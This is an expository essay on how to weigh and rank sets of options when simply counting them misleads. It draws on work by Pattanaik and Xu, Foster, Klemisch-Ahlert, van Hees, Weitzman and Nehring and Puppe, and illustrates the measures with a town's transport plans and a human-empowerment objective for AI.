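# How to weigh sets of options when they cannot simply be added up

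## What options are and what it means to add them up

People care about what they are able to do as well as what they end up doing. A new bus line is worth something to a town's residents even in weeks when they stay at home. Anyone who wants to compare two policies by what they let people do has to value whole sets of options, and the simplest method is to count each person's options and add up the counts. This method is misleading because options can duplicate one another, some seldom succeed, and one person's option can remove another's. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ways of weighing sets of options that avoid these errors, but they disagree about which weights can be defended.

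Welfare economists took up the question because they were unhappy with judging a choice by its result alone. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. If only results matter, it makes no difference whether engineering is the one job open to her or one of many good ones, since she becomes an engineer either way. The economist Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at a person's capability set, the range of lives she could choose to lead. Foster thinks the main challenge for this approach is measuring how much choice the set contains.

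Philosophers of freedom have a related worry about what is being measured. Carter (2004) argues that freedom differs from freedom of choice, and that economists and political philosophers have either missed the distinction or drawn it in the wrong place. He hopes that drawing it correctly will help with the dispute over whether similarity between a person's options matters.

The AI researchers have a more practical reason. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for an AI system that would act to preserve and increase human power, by which they mean people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system forms no beliefs about what people want, because human goals change and are hard to identify. It needs a number for how much people could do, and someone has to decide how to add it up across goals and people.

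### Options, futures and weights

An option set, which economists usually call an "opportunity set", contains the outcomes a person can bring about by choosing, given the situation. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes the usual model, in which the options exclude one another and the person can have any one of them just by choosing it. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) includes whether options are exclusive among the questions to settle before ranking anything, since a set of possible life courses, of which a person gets only one, differs from a list of freedoms she holds all at once.

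An option set doesn't show why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues imagine a man who cannot become a football player. He arguably loses more freedom if the state bars him because he is black than if a physical handicap prevents him from playing, yet his option set is the same in both cases.

A reachable future is a later state of the world that some course of action can bring about with positive probability. This is a weaker condition than being able to have that future just by choosing it. If a car starts one morning in five, a day at the sea is a reachable future for its owner, even though the car will probably not start.

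Optionality is the value or amount of choice that an option set gives before the person has chosen anything. The value and the amount can differ. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, found that a large majority of participants ranked sets by size when asked how much freedom the sets gave, but followed a mixture of rules when asked about welfare. The pattern held across countries. This is decent evidence that people distinguish between the two, but it doesn't show which one a town or an AI system ought to care about.

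A weight, finally, is the number that says how much an outcome, goal, person or moment counts in the total.

### A town with three transport plans

Suppose that a town has two residents, Ana and Ben, and must choose among three transport plans.

| Plan | Ana's options | Ben's options | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8: six departures to the same city, the sea, the hills | 1: the shop | 9 |
| B | 4: city, sea, hills, lake | 3: shop, city, sea | 7 |
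| C | 4: shop on foot, city by bus, sea by car, hills by car | 4: the same four | 8 |

Plan C has one car, which carries one person. The plain sum ranks A first, C second and B last, but that order looks wrong.

Many readers will object that the six departures, all to one place, make up two thirds of Plan A's total. Others will notice that Ben can get only to the shop under the plan that ranks first. The total of 8 for Plan C is also a little suspect, because Ben can't drive to the sea on a day when Ana has the car.

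### The test for adding

A measure V assigns a number to each set of options. V is additive if each option has a fixed value and a set's number is the sum of its members' values. If every option is worth 1, the result is the counting rule, under which one set gives more freedom than another if and only if it has more members. Ryan presents the 1990 theorem by Pattanaik and Xu that derives this rule from a few short axioms.

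There is a simple test. For any two option sets S and T, an additive measure satisfies

V(S or T) + V(S and T) = V(S) + V(T),

where "S or T" contains the options that are in at least one of the sets and "S and T" contains those that are in both. Let S be {city, sea} and T be {sea, hills}. The left side adds up city, sea and hills, and then the sea again. The right side adds up the same four items in a different order.

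Conversely, if the empty set has value 0 and the equation holds for every pair of sets, V must be a sum of fixed weights, as *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) proves. To see why, let T be a single option that S lacks. The two sets share nothing, so the equation becomes V(S or T) = V(S) + V(T), and the new option adds its own value whatever else is there. Any set can be built up one option at a time, so its value is the sum of the values of its members.

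A measure is submodular if the left side is never greater than the right, which means that an option never adds more when more options are already there. It is supermodular if the inequality runs the other way. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates both with the price a typical person would pay for things at breakfast. Coffee and tea both wake you up, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate prices. Coffee and milk are worth more than the sum of theirs, and lemon and milk are worth exactly the sum.

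But once tea is included, lemon and milk each make the other less valuable, because nobody wants both in one cup. One successful check is therefore not enough to show that values add up, since the equation has to hold for every pair of sets. Bilmes's full example is submodular for some sets, supermodular for others and additive for a few.

Breakfast items can be had together, but Ana can choose only one of her destinations. When options exclude one another like this, overlap seems to be the more common problem, since a second departure to the city adds little to the first. Options can also be worth more together than their separate values added up, as happens when somebody lists the legs of a journey separately. A bus out and a bus back are each nearly useless alone but valuable as a pair. Listing the round trip as one option solves this.

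### Unequal weights, or no weights at all

Two complaints about the plain sum are easy to confuse.

One is that the options don't all matter equally. If the shop matters three times as much to Ben as the lake does to Ana, the town can give the shop a weight of 3 and the lake a weight of 1, and still add them up. Foster calls this a weighted cardinality rule. It passes the test above, and the town only has to change the numbers it adds.

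The other complaint is that no fixed weights would work. Suppose that any single bus to the city is exactly as good for Ana as the trip to the sea, and that a second bus to the city adds hardly anything. The sets {8:00 bus} and {sea} are then equally good, so the 8:00 bus and the sea must have equal weights. Now add the 9:00 bus to each set. {sea, 9:00 bus} is clearly better than {8:00 bus, 9:00 bus}, because it lets Ana choose between the sea and the city instead of between two times to reach the city. But adding the 9:00 bus adds the same weight to both sets, so their sums are still equal, and no choice of weights gets both comparisons right.

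Giving each of the six departures a weight of one sixth puts too low a value on the service in a town with a single bus to the city. That town gets only one sixth, although the six departures together correctly come to 1.

This argument relies only on how the sets rank, so it is stronger than showing that the equation fails. The square of the count also fails the equation, but it ranks one person's option sets exactly as the count does, so nobody would call it a different view of freedom. The serious problem for adding up options arises when no additive measure ranks the sets correctly.

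The example of the two buses violates a condition economists call independence. Under this condition, adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, must not change their order. Foster identifies it as the standard separability condition behind additive measures. He objects only to the part about removing options and regards the part about adding them as beyond dispute. But the example seems to be a counterexample to that part too. If the 8:00 bus is slightly better than the sea, adding the 9:00 bus to both sets reverses their order.

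Even a ranking that satisfies independence may not come from adding up weights on the options. *Ranking sets additively in decisional contexts* (Alcantud and Arlegi, 2006) cites a result by Fishburn that the number of conditions needed to characterise the additive rankings has no upper bound as the number of options grows.

A theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, which Barberà and colleagues report, suggests what a defender of weights has to believe. Options are scarce in the theorem's model, so each option can be in only a limited number of people's option sets. The three assume that a set always gives more freedom than any smaller set inside it, and that merely reallocating options among people cannot make everyone freer. It follows that there are weights whose sums rank the option sets. But suppose Ana has two buses to the city, Ben has two buses to the sea, and they swap one for one.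 Each can now reach both places, and it is hard to deny that the reallocation has made both freer. Someone who thinks duplicates add little should therefore reject the second assumption, and without it the theorem does not guarantee that weights exist.

### Bits of choice

Counts can also mislead because they treat every added option alike. Going from one option to two gives a person a choice where she had none, while going from seven to eight is a minor improvement, yet both raise the count by one. Bits of choice are the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of options, so each doubling adds one bit. If Ana can choose among k outcomes and is sure to get the one she picks, she has log₂ k bits, so 1 option gives her 0 bits, 2 give her 1, 4 give her 2 and 8 give her 3. The number is called "effective" because unreliable options count as less than one each.

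Heitzig and Potham argue for the logarithm from a set of axioms. One is that when two situations don't affect each other, a person's power over both together should be the sum of her power over each. Suppose Ana picks one of 4 destinations on Saturday and, independently, one of 2 on Sunday. She has 4 × 2 = 8 possible weekends, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, 2 bits + 1 bit = 3 bits. So bits add across independent choices, even though the options within a single choice may not.

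The power of a person with no options would be the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so a person's power never falls below 0 bits.

In the town, Plan A gives Ana 3 bits and Ben 0. Plan B gives Ana 2 and Ben about 1.58, and Plan C gives them 2 each if we ignore that they share a car. The totals are 3, about 3.58 and 4, so Plan A drops from first place to last.

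Using bits changes less than it seems to. For one person with sure options, bits rank sets exactly as the count does, and Ana's six departures still count as six options. If they counted as one, she would have three places to go and about 1.58 bits. Adding Ana's bits to Ben's is a separate decision, and the argument about independent weekends doesn't support it because that argument concerns one person. Heitzig and Potham themselves use a different formula to combine people's bits.

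### What a weight can attach to

The most obvious thing to weight is an outcome, for example by counting the sea twice as much as the shop. A weight can also go on a possible goal, which in Heitzig and Potham's model is a set of states, any of which would satisfy the person. The goal "be by the water" includes both the sea and the lake, and "be in the city by noon" might include four of the six departures. They treat all possible goals alike, though they mention that a designer could use estimates of what the person is likely to want.

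Weights can also attach to people. The town may decide that raising Ben from 0 bits to 1 matters more than raising Ana from 3 to 4. Heitzig and Potham's formula uses a strong form of this weighting, in which a person's weight shrinks to zero as her power grows without limit.

Adding up options also means combining them across time and chance. A bus to the hills tomorrow and the same bus in ten years may not count equally, and the car may not start or the council may cancel the bus line. Heitzig and Potham's objective combines goals into a figure for each person, then people into a figure for each moment, then moments into a figure for each course that events might take, and finally those courses into one number. A weight at one stage cannot correct a mistake at another. For example, if the town counts Ben's options ten times over, that does not change the fact that six of the options on Ana's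 timetable go to the same city.

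## Counting options and why the count fails

There is a serious argument for ranking option sets by counting their members. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank sets this way. They did not see the result as support for counting, which they called a "naive principle".

The theorem is about the relation "gives at least as much freedom as" between option sets with at least one member. Pattanaik and Xu assume that this relation is transitive, so if A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C. They don't assume that every two sets are comparable. They also leave out how much a person would enjoy the options, because they want to measure the value that freedom has in itself. The axioms are:

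1. Any two sets with one member each give equal freedom (the no-choice axiom).
2. Two options together give more freedom than either of them alone (monotonicity).
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, keeps their order (independence).

The no-choice axiom rests on the thought that a person with only one option has no choice at all, whatever that option is.

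### From the axioms to the count

Foster proves the theorem in three steps, using independence to extend the axioms about small sets to sets of any size.

By the no-choice axiom, the sets {a} and {c} give equal freedom. By independence, they still do after p and then q are added to both, so {a, p, q} and {c, p, q} give equal freedom. Exchanging one member of a set for another therefore leaves the amount of freedom unchanged. A series of such exchanges can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size give equal freedom.

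Next, take a set such as {a, p, q} and an option x outside it. By monotonicity, {a, x} gives more freedom than {a}. Adding p and q to both keeps that order, so {a, x, p, q} gives more freedom than {a, p, q}. The same argument works for any set, so adding a new option always increases freedom.

Finally, suppose that A has five members and B has three. Any three members of A give exactly as much freedom as B, because the sizes match. Putting back the other two, one at a time, increases freedom at each step, so A gives more freedom than B. The same argument works for any two sizes, and the result is the counting rule. It also follows that any two sets are comparable, even though this was not one of the assumptions.

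Foster then weakens the axioms to see which of them the theorem depends on. If he requires only that a second option never reduce freedom, this allows just one more ranking, in which all sets give equal freedom. If he also keeps only the half of the independence axiom that covers adding options, and lets a strict difference become a tie, he gets counts with a ceiling. With a ceiling of three, a fourth option adds nothing. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the key to the theorem, because even when the other axioms are weakened, the only possible rankings are counts, with or without a ceiling, and the ranking in which all sets are equal.

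### Good options and bad ones

The most common complaint about the no-choice axiom is that it ignores the quality of the options. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) imagines one option that guarantees a person enough food and basic liberties, and another that means starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. She doesn't accept that a person with only the good option and a person with only the bad one are equally free, as the axiom implies.

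Amartya Sen made a related objection in 1990. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004) reports that Sen blamed the theorem's odd results less on independence than on the decision to ignore preferences. On this view, how much freedom a set gives depends at least partly on what the person would want from it.

One reasonable reply is that someone whose only available life is good is luckier than someone whose only available life is terrible, but neither has anything to choose between. Van Hees takes roughly this position, holding that preferences affect the value of a person's freedom but not how much of it she has. This defends the no-choice axiom as a claim about the amount of choice, but makes it a poor guide to which set of options a policy should provide.

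People disagree about the axiom. Ferreira et al. asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare health insurance plans, each with a short list of hospitals and their percentage ratings for staff and comfort. In one comparison, each plan offered a single hospital, rated 80% on both measures in one plan and 60% on both in the other. About 55% of participants said the two plans gave the same freedom of choice, but 42% said the plan with the better hospital gave more.

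Monotonicity had more support in the survey. When a second hospital was added to a list of one, and neither was better on both ratings, 79% of participants thought the longer list gave more freedom. Combined with independence, this modest axiom implies that every added option increases freedom, however bad it is, and that claim had less support. When a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort was added to two good ones, 55% of participants thought freedom increased and 15% thought it decreased. Some of that 15% may have worried that a patient would pick the terrible hospital by mistake, which is a worry about welfare more than about choice.

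### The red car, the blue car and the train

Pattanaik and Xu themselves object that counting ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a person can travel by train, in a blue car or in a red car. The no-choice axiom implies that {train} and {blue car} give equal freedom. Independence then implies that they still give equal freedom when the red car is added to both, making {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}. But a choice between a train and a car seems more of a choice than one between two colours of car.

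Van Hees reports that Pattanaik and Xu regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility theorem, because the axioms look attractive individually but together produce a rule too naive to accept. At least one axiom must therefore be dropped. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping independence, because it applies regardless of how similar the new option is to those already in each set. The red car, for example, is almost a duplicate of the blue car but very different from the train.

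Klemisch-Ahlert considers unequal weights, so that options which are unacceptable on grounds such as human rights can count for less. These weights handle her starvation example well enough, but they don't help with the train if it weighs the same as the blue car. As with the two buses to the city, the new option then adds the same amount to both sets, and the weighted sum gives the same wrong answer as the count.

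Someone might reply that the train should simply have a larger weight than the blue car. To see why this fails, suppose there are two trains, at 8:00 and 8:10, which are as alike as the two cars. Two comparisons now seem right:

- {8:00 train, red car} gives more choice than {blue car, red car}.
- {blue car, 8:10 train} gives more choice than {8:00 train, 8:10 train}.

In a weighted sum, the red car cancels because it is on both sides of the top comparison, so the 8:00 train must weigh more than the blue car. The bottom comparison requires the blue car to weigh more than the 8:00 train. No fixed weights can satisfy both requirements, so the problem is adding fixed weights at all.

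This example, like the two buses, is evidence against the half of independence that Foster keeps. So Foster may be right that the no-choice axiom explains why the theorem yields a count in particular, but giving up that axiom doesn't solve the problem of similar options.

The hospital survey suggests that fewer people share the intuition about the train than one might expect. Ferreira et al. asked about a hospital with 80% on both ratings and another with 70% for staff and 90% for comfort. When each hospital was the only option, 65% of participants said that the two gave the same freedom, and 11% favoured the 70/90 hospital. Another comparison added an 80/75 hospital to each side. Because this hospital closely resembles the 80/80 one, anyone who discounts similar options should see more freedom in the set that contains the 70/90 hospital. Only 16% did, and 63% still said that the two sets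 gave the same freedom.

Across all fifteen comparisons, plain counting was the best fit for 38% of participants, and other rules based mainly on size were the best fit for another 30%. That 30% includes the roughly 2% best fitted by a rule that counts only dissimilar options. Haste doesn't seem to explain the counting, since the fastest quarter of participants were less likely to follow the plain count.

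This is some evidence that independence describes the way many people judge freedom, but it isn't a very sharp test of the objection. The figures are totals, so they don't show how many individuals changed their answers, and two pairs of percentages differ much less vividly than a car and a train. More participants might have cared about the difference if one hospital had been around the corner and the other in a different city.

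### Ranking sets by their range

Klemisch-Ahlert drops independence and looks at how far the options spread. She treats each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable characteristics, such as the time and cost of a journey. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or gaps that contains all the points. For two points this is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. A new option increases freedom if it lies outside the hull of the existing options and otherwise makes no difference.

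She adds that freedom stays the same if the whole set shifts to another part of the space or flips along one of the dimensions. Together with transitivity, these requirements yield her rule that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B if B's hull can be shifted and flipped to fit inside A's.

Suppose that the blue car takes 40 minutes, the red car 41 and the train 60. The two cars span 1 minute, while the red car and the train span 19, so the red car and the train offer more choice than the two cars, as they should. The no-choice axiom still holds, because any single point can be shifted onto any other, so the range rule does not answer Sen's complaint or Klemisch-Ahlert's own example of starvation.

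When cost is included, at 10 euros per trip for either car and 6 for the train, the rule no longer ranks the two pairs. The line between the two cars runs along the time dimension only, while the line between the red car and the train slopes because they differ in both time and cost. Neither line can be shifted or flipped to fit inside the other. Allowing rotations would make more sets comparable, but Klemisch-Ahlert sensibly declines to because a minute and a euro may not matter equally to freedom. Her rule therefore settles the example that motivated the search for a new rule if a single scale describes the options, but not if they differ in both time and cost.

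Under this rule, options between the extremes also add nothing. A bus service with departures only at 6:00 and 22:00 has the same range as an hourly service between those times, which has fifteen more departures. Klemisch-Ahlert defends the hull partly on the grounds that people choose repeatedly or might choose by lottery, so their average outcome can lie anywhere between the extremes. A passenger who takes each of the two buses half the time leaves at 14:00 on average, but this doesn't help her if she has to leave at 14:00 for an appointment. Klemisch-Ahlert concedes that the single choice matters less when one looks at averages.

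She accepts a similar result for free speech, which she thinks depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. Van Hees finds this odd. Many Western countries permit every position except those of the extreme right, and under the range rule their citizens would have less freedom of speech than people who may express only the two extremes.

One repair is to use both criteria. Comparing sets by range first and using the count to break ties ranks the hourly bus service above the service with two departures. But the objection about speech remains, because the ranges differ in that case and the count is never used. Comparing by count first ranks three nearly identical cars above a car and a train. Klemisch-Ahlert also describes a cautious version that ranks two sets only when the criteria don't contradict each other, which leaves even more sets unranked than range alone. None of the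 three combinations satisfies independence.

### What counting has in its favour

The best defence of counting is that it requires no judgement of what is worth choosing. Suppose a government weights options by their worth and bans a religion it considers worthless. Its own measure would show no loss of freedom, but a count would show a loss whatever the government thinks of the religion. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* argues that neutrality requires a pure counting component, and connects this to the idea that liberty has a value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. The argument is only for a component, so it leaves room for considerations other than the count.

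Foster makes a more limited case for counting. If someone has no information that distinguishes one option from another, ignoring such information is not a serious flaw in the count. But he adds that people's preferences are often available, and that anyone who wants to disregard them has to explain why.

Counting options is less neutral than it looks because it gives every option the same weight. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that without choosing weights, we can rank one set above another only if it contains the other, because only then does it rank higher under all positive weights. Without weights, we can say that {train, red car} gives more freedom than {train}, but not that it gives more freedom than {blue car}. Counting ranks many more pairs of sets, but only the decision to weight options equally supports those extra rankings. Counting also requires deciding whether the red car and the blue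 car are two options or one.

I think the neutrality argument shows that a measure shouldn't let officials dismiss options they dislike, but it doesn't show that a second car adds as much choice as a train. A person can notice that two cars are alike without judging whether either is worth having.

That leaves a choice between dropping independence and keeping it with more information about the options. Someone who keeps it can use unequal weights to deal with starvation or rotten hospitals, but she has to accept that a red car adds as much to a blue car as it does to an equally weighted train. If she can't accept this, she has to drop independence, and she still needs more information. If the train and the blue car differ only in name, swapping the names turns {train, red car} into {blue car, red car}, so she has no basis for ranking either pair higher. To rank them, she has to know which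 options are alike or what people might want from them.

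## Weighting options by how different they are

Anyone who drops independence because two cars are nearly the same option has to say which options are alike. Much of the work on this comes from economists who wanted to measure how much diversity is lost when a species dies out, and many of their measures apply to option sets with little change. The measures differ mainly in how much information about similarity they require, from just a list of the pairs that are alike to a weight for every property that options might share.

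### Counting groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu's *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000) proposes a rule that treats any two options as either similar or not. The rule divides a set into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and the number of groups is the measure. If Ana's six departures to the city are all similar, and neither the sea nor the hills is similar to anything else, her eight options under Plan A form 3 groups. Plan B gives her 4 groups, or 3 if the lake is similar to the sea.

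*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) gives the axioms that lead to this rule. Sets with one member still tie. When all the options in a set are similar to each other, a new option adds diversity if and only if it is dissimilar to at least one of them. The last axiom replaces independence. Suppose set A is at least as diverse as set B, and each gains a batch of mutually similar options, with A's batch at least as diverse as B's. Then A must stay at least as diverse as B, provided that its batch increases the number of groups in A.

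The proviso blocks the argument that the train and the blue car are interchangeable. {train} and {blue car} tie, and the red car forms a new group when added to {train}, so {train, red car} is at least as diverse as {blue car, red car}. The reverse doesn't follow, because the red car doesn't form a new group when added to {blue car}.

Van Hees objects that a yes-or-no judgement of similarity loses too much information. He compares a blue train with a red bus and with a glass of red wine. The bus is more like the train than the wine is, but if all three count as dissimilar, the train and the bus give as much choice as the train and the wine.

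Another objection is that similarity isn't transitive, so the groups are ill defined. Suppose Ana's buses leave hourly from 8:00 to 13:00, and two departures are similar if they are at most an hour apart. The 9:00 bus is similar to both the 8:00 and the 10:00, which are not similar to each other, so similarity doesn't determine which of them to group it with.

Bossert and colleagues use a case like this to show that the number of groups is well defined even when an option could belong to more than one group. The 9:00 bus can join either neighbour, and there are two groups either way. Ana's six departures make 3 groups by the same method, so she has 5 groups in all.

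This answers the objection as stated, but counting groups has two problems. If Ana has only the 9:00 bus, adding the 10:00 doesn't add a group. If she has the 8:00 and the 9:00, it does. An option can therefore add more when more options are already there, so the measure isn't submodular, which is strange for a rule meant to discount duplicates. The total also depends on the cut-off. If departures up to two hours apart count as similar, Ana has 4 groups instead of 5. It seems better to answer the objection without sorting options into separate groups.

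### Comparing pairs without numbers

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, allow degrees of dissimilarity but put no numbers on them. They expect most biologists to accept that a bee differs more from a chimpanzee than a salmon does from a trout, but not that the difference is exactly twice as large. They start by ranking all pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, and their "maxi-max" rule compares two sets by the most dissimilar pair in each.

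The rule follows from three axioms. The first is that sets of two options rank by how different their two options are. The second is that a set is at least as diverse as any smaller set inside it. The third is that if a set A is at least as diverse as every two of three batches of options combined, it is at least as diverse as all three combined, and the same holds for "more diverse".

The third axiom is the most doubtful because it prevents several moderate differences from ever outweighing a large one. Bervoets and Gravel give an example with four ways to travel between two cities, in which walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair. {Foot, train} is therefore more diverse than {bike, car, train}, which they find reasonable. But {foot, train} also ties with the set of all four, which they concede is somewhat counterintuitive.

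The result for Ana is no better. Suppose the sea and the hills are her most dissimilar pair. Five of the six departures to the city then add nothing, as we would hope, but the sixth adds nothing either, so by this measure she would lose no choice if every bus to the city stopped running. Using the next most dissimilar pairs to break ties would give the city some value, but the most dissimilar pair would still have what Bervoets and Gravel call a "veto power" over everything else. To weigh many moderate differences against one large one, we need to know how large each is.

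### Building a total from distances

Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) uses numerical distances. The total starts with the value of a single option, and each further option adds its distance to the nearest option already in the set:

v(S with x added) − v(S) = the smallest distance from x to any member of S.

Suppose that two departures to the city are 0.1 apart, trips to different destinations are 1 apart, and the first option is worth 1. Under Plan A, Ana gets 1 for the first bus, 0.1 for each of the other five, 1 for the sea and 1 for the hills, for a total of 3.5. The total ranges from 3, the group count, if the departures are identical, to 8, the plain count, if they differ as much as the destinations do.

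Which plan is better can also depend on the distances. Plan B gives Ana 4 if the lake is as far from the sea as from everywhere else. If the lake and the sea are only 0.4 apart, Plan B gives her 3.4, slightly less than Plan A.

The recursion can give different totals depending on the order in which we add the options. Suppose that buses leave at 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00, that we measure distance in hours, and that the first bus we add has no value. Adding them in order of time gives 1 + 1 = 2, but adding the 10:00 before the 9:00 gives 2 + 1 = 3. Nehring and Puppe report in *Diversity* that Weitzman showed the order is irrelevant only if the distances are ultrametric, which means that among any three options the two largest distances are equal. The distances between Ana's eight options satisfy this condition, but differences between clock times don't.

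Distances in a family tree of species can satisfy this condition, although real measurements may not do so exactly. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman 1993) lists estimated genetic distances between the fifteen living species of crane. The demoiselle crane is 417 units from the black crowned crane and 382 from the grey crowned crane, but these distances would be equal if the condition held exactly. The same figures show why a species can't have a fixed weight. The black crowned crane's nearest relative is the grey crowned crane, 86 units away. If the grey crowned crane died out, the nearest relative would be 336 units away, so losing the black crowned crane would then remove far more diversity.

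Weitzman also proposed a more general recursion for distances that aren't ultrametric. Bossert and colleagues show how to calculate the same measure by removing options one at a time. At each step, they remove the option with the smallest distance to another option, settling ties by comparing the next smallest distances. The measure is the sum of the distances between each removed option and its nearest neighbour at the time of removal.

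For the three buses, the 9:00 goes first because it is an hour from both of the others, and we record 1. The 8:00 and the 10:00 are 2 hours apart, so the total is 3. This settles the order, but it makes the 10:00 add more to two buses than to one. The 9:00 and 10:00 together score 1, so the 10:00 adds 1 to the 9:00 alone. The 8:00 and 9:00 also score 1, so adding the 10:00 raises the score by 2, to 3. Nehring and Puppe object to the general recursion for this reason, since an option should not add more diversity to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it.

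### How far is an option from a set?

The recursion measures how far a new option is from a set by looking only at the nearest member. Van Hees tried other definitions and found that each led to an impossibility or to a ranking he could not accept. He kept the no-choice axiom and replaced independence with conditions that take distance into account:

- **Restricted independence.** If two sets give equal freedom and both gain the same option, the set that was further from the option now gives more. If one set already gives more freedom and is at least as far from the option as the other set, it stays ahead.
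- **Composition.** If either of two options could join a set, the one further from the set adds more freedom, and options at equal distances add the same amount.

If the distance from an option to a set is measured to the set's nearest member, restricted independence contradicts the no-choice axiom once there are four evenly spaced options. For example, if the options are buses at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, the no-choice axiom implies that {8:00} and {11:00} give equal freedom.

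If we add the 10:00 bus to both {8:00} and {11:00}, then {8:00, 10:00} gives more freedom than {10:00, 11:00}, because the 10:00 is two hours from the 8:00 but only one from the 11:00. If we then add the 9:00, which is an hour from the nearest bus in each set, the first set stays ahead, so {8:00, 9:00, 10:00} gives more freedom than {9:00, 10:00, 11:00}. But if we add the 9:00 first and the 10:00 second, the same reasoning puts {9:00, 10:00, 11:00} ahead.

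Using the furthest member instead of the nearest leads to the same kind of contradiction. A weighted mixture of the two fails with five evenly spaced options, if composition also covers adding different options to different sets. Giving up transitivity or the no-choice axiom doesn't help much. The argument about the four buses doesn't use transitivity, and van Hees has another proof for the nearest-member distance that uses transitivity and composition without the no-choice axiom.

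He then turned to definitions that use the distances to all members. If the distance to a set is the sum of those distances, one ranking does satisfy all the conditions so far. It scores each set by adding up the distances between all pairs of its members. But near-copies can add a lot to this score. With the distances used for Ana above, one bus, the sea and the hills score 3. Adding a second bus raises the score by 2.1, because it is 0.1 from the first bus and 1 from both the sea and the hills. Adding a lake instead, at a distance of 1 from all three, would raise the score by 3, so the near-copy adds 70% as much as a new destination.

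To rule this out, van Hees added a condition on small differences. An option far from every member of a set must add at least as much freedom as an option that almost duplicates one of them. This condition clashes with composition. Suppose Ana has buses at 8:00 and 12:00 and can get another at either 10:00 or 7:55. The 10:00 is two hours from both, while the 7:55 nearly duplicates the 8:00, so the 10:00 should add at least as much freedom. But the distances from the 10:00 add up to 4 hours and those from the 7:55 to 4 hours and 10 minutes, so composition requires the 7:55 to add more. Averaging the distances gives the same ranking, and a mixture of the sum and the distance to the nearest member fails once there are enough evenly spaced options.

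One way to keep diversity in the measure is to drop the condition on small differences. This allows the sum of distances, but that sum gives duplicates far too much value. Another way is to weaken the independence condition, as Bossert and colleagues do while keeping the nearest-member distance. Their version applies only when each new option would be the first one their procedure removes and the two new options are equally far from the sets they join. This leads back to Weitzman's general measure and its problem with the 10:00 bus.

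The most promising choice is to stop calculating the distance to a set from the distances to its members. We could instead define an option's distance from a set as the amount it adds to the set's value. Restricted independence and composition then hold automatically, but they no longer help rank anything, so we have to determine the amounts some other way.

A defender of counting could deny, as Carter does, that diversity affects how much freedom a person has. Van Hees sets that view aside, but he shows that the counting rule satisfies his distance-based conditions only if all options are equally far from each other.

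### Counting each attribute once

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the attributes that make options similar. Each attribute a has a weight λₐ, which is never negative. The value of an option set A is

v(A) = Σ λₐ, summed over every attribute a that at least one option in A has.

An attribute counts once, however many options have it. If Ana's weights are 0.9 for "goes to the city", 0.1 for each departure time, and 1 each for the sea and the hills, then Plan A gives her 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. A single bus to the city is worth 1, the same as the sea, and a second adds only 0.1.

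The measure is submodular because a new option adds only the weights of attributes that the set lacks. Suppose that T contains every option in S. Any attribute missing from T is also missing from S, so a new option adds to S every attribute that it adds to T. It may also add attributes to S that T's extra options already supply. Since no weight is negative, the option never adds more to T than to S.

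This also resolves the example that fixed weights on options could not handle. {8:00 bus} and {sea} are both worth 1. Adding the 9:00 bus to each makes {8:00 bus, 9:00 bus} worth 1.1 and {sea, 9:00 bus} worth 2.

The total of 3.5 matches Weitzman's recursion because Ana's attributes form a hierarchy, in which any two attributes with an option in common are nested. Nehring and Puppe report a theorem that the recursion works exactly when the attributes have this structure. Here, each departure time is nested inside "goes to the city". If "leaves before noon" also mattered and applied to the sea trip as well as the early buses, it would overlap with "goes to the city" without either containing the other, and the recursion could fail.

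Attributes that cut across each other also solve the problem of intransitive similarity. The 8:00 and 9:00 buses can share one attribute and the 9:00 and 10:00 another, while the 8:00 and 10:00 share neither, so we don't have to choose one group for the 9:00.

Attributes can carry information that pairwise distances miss. Nehring and Puppe prove this with points on a four-dimensional cube, and their example works equally well with trips:

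| Trip | Leaves | Length | Place | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | morning | day | inland | alone |
| 2 | morning | day | coast | group |
| 3 | afternoon | day | coast | alone |
| 4 | morning | overnight | coast | alone |
| 5 | afternoon | day | inland | group |

One set contains trips 1 to 4, and a second replaces trip 4 with trip 5. In both sets, any two trips differ in exactly two of the four columns, so a measure based only on the number of differences between pairs must rank the sets equally. But the first set offers a choice in every column, while the second contains only day trips.

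This seems a serious problem for distance-based measures. Nehring and Puppe show that pairwise dissimilarities suffice only if the attributes contain no cycles. In the simplest cycle, each pair of three options shares an attribute that the third lacks. Such cycles are easy to find. The sea and the lake are both by the water, the lake and the hills are both inland, and Ana might be able to reach the sea and the hills by car, but not the lake.

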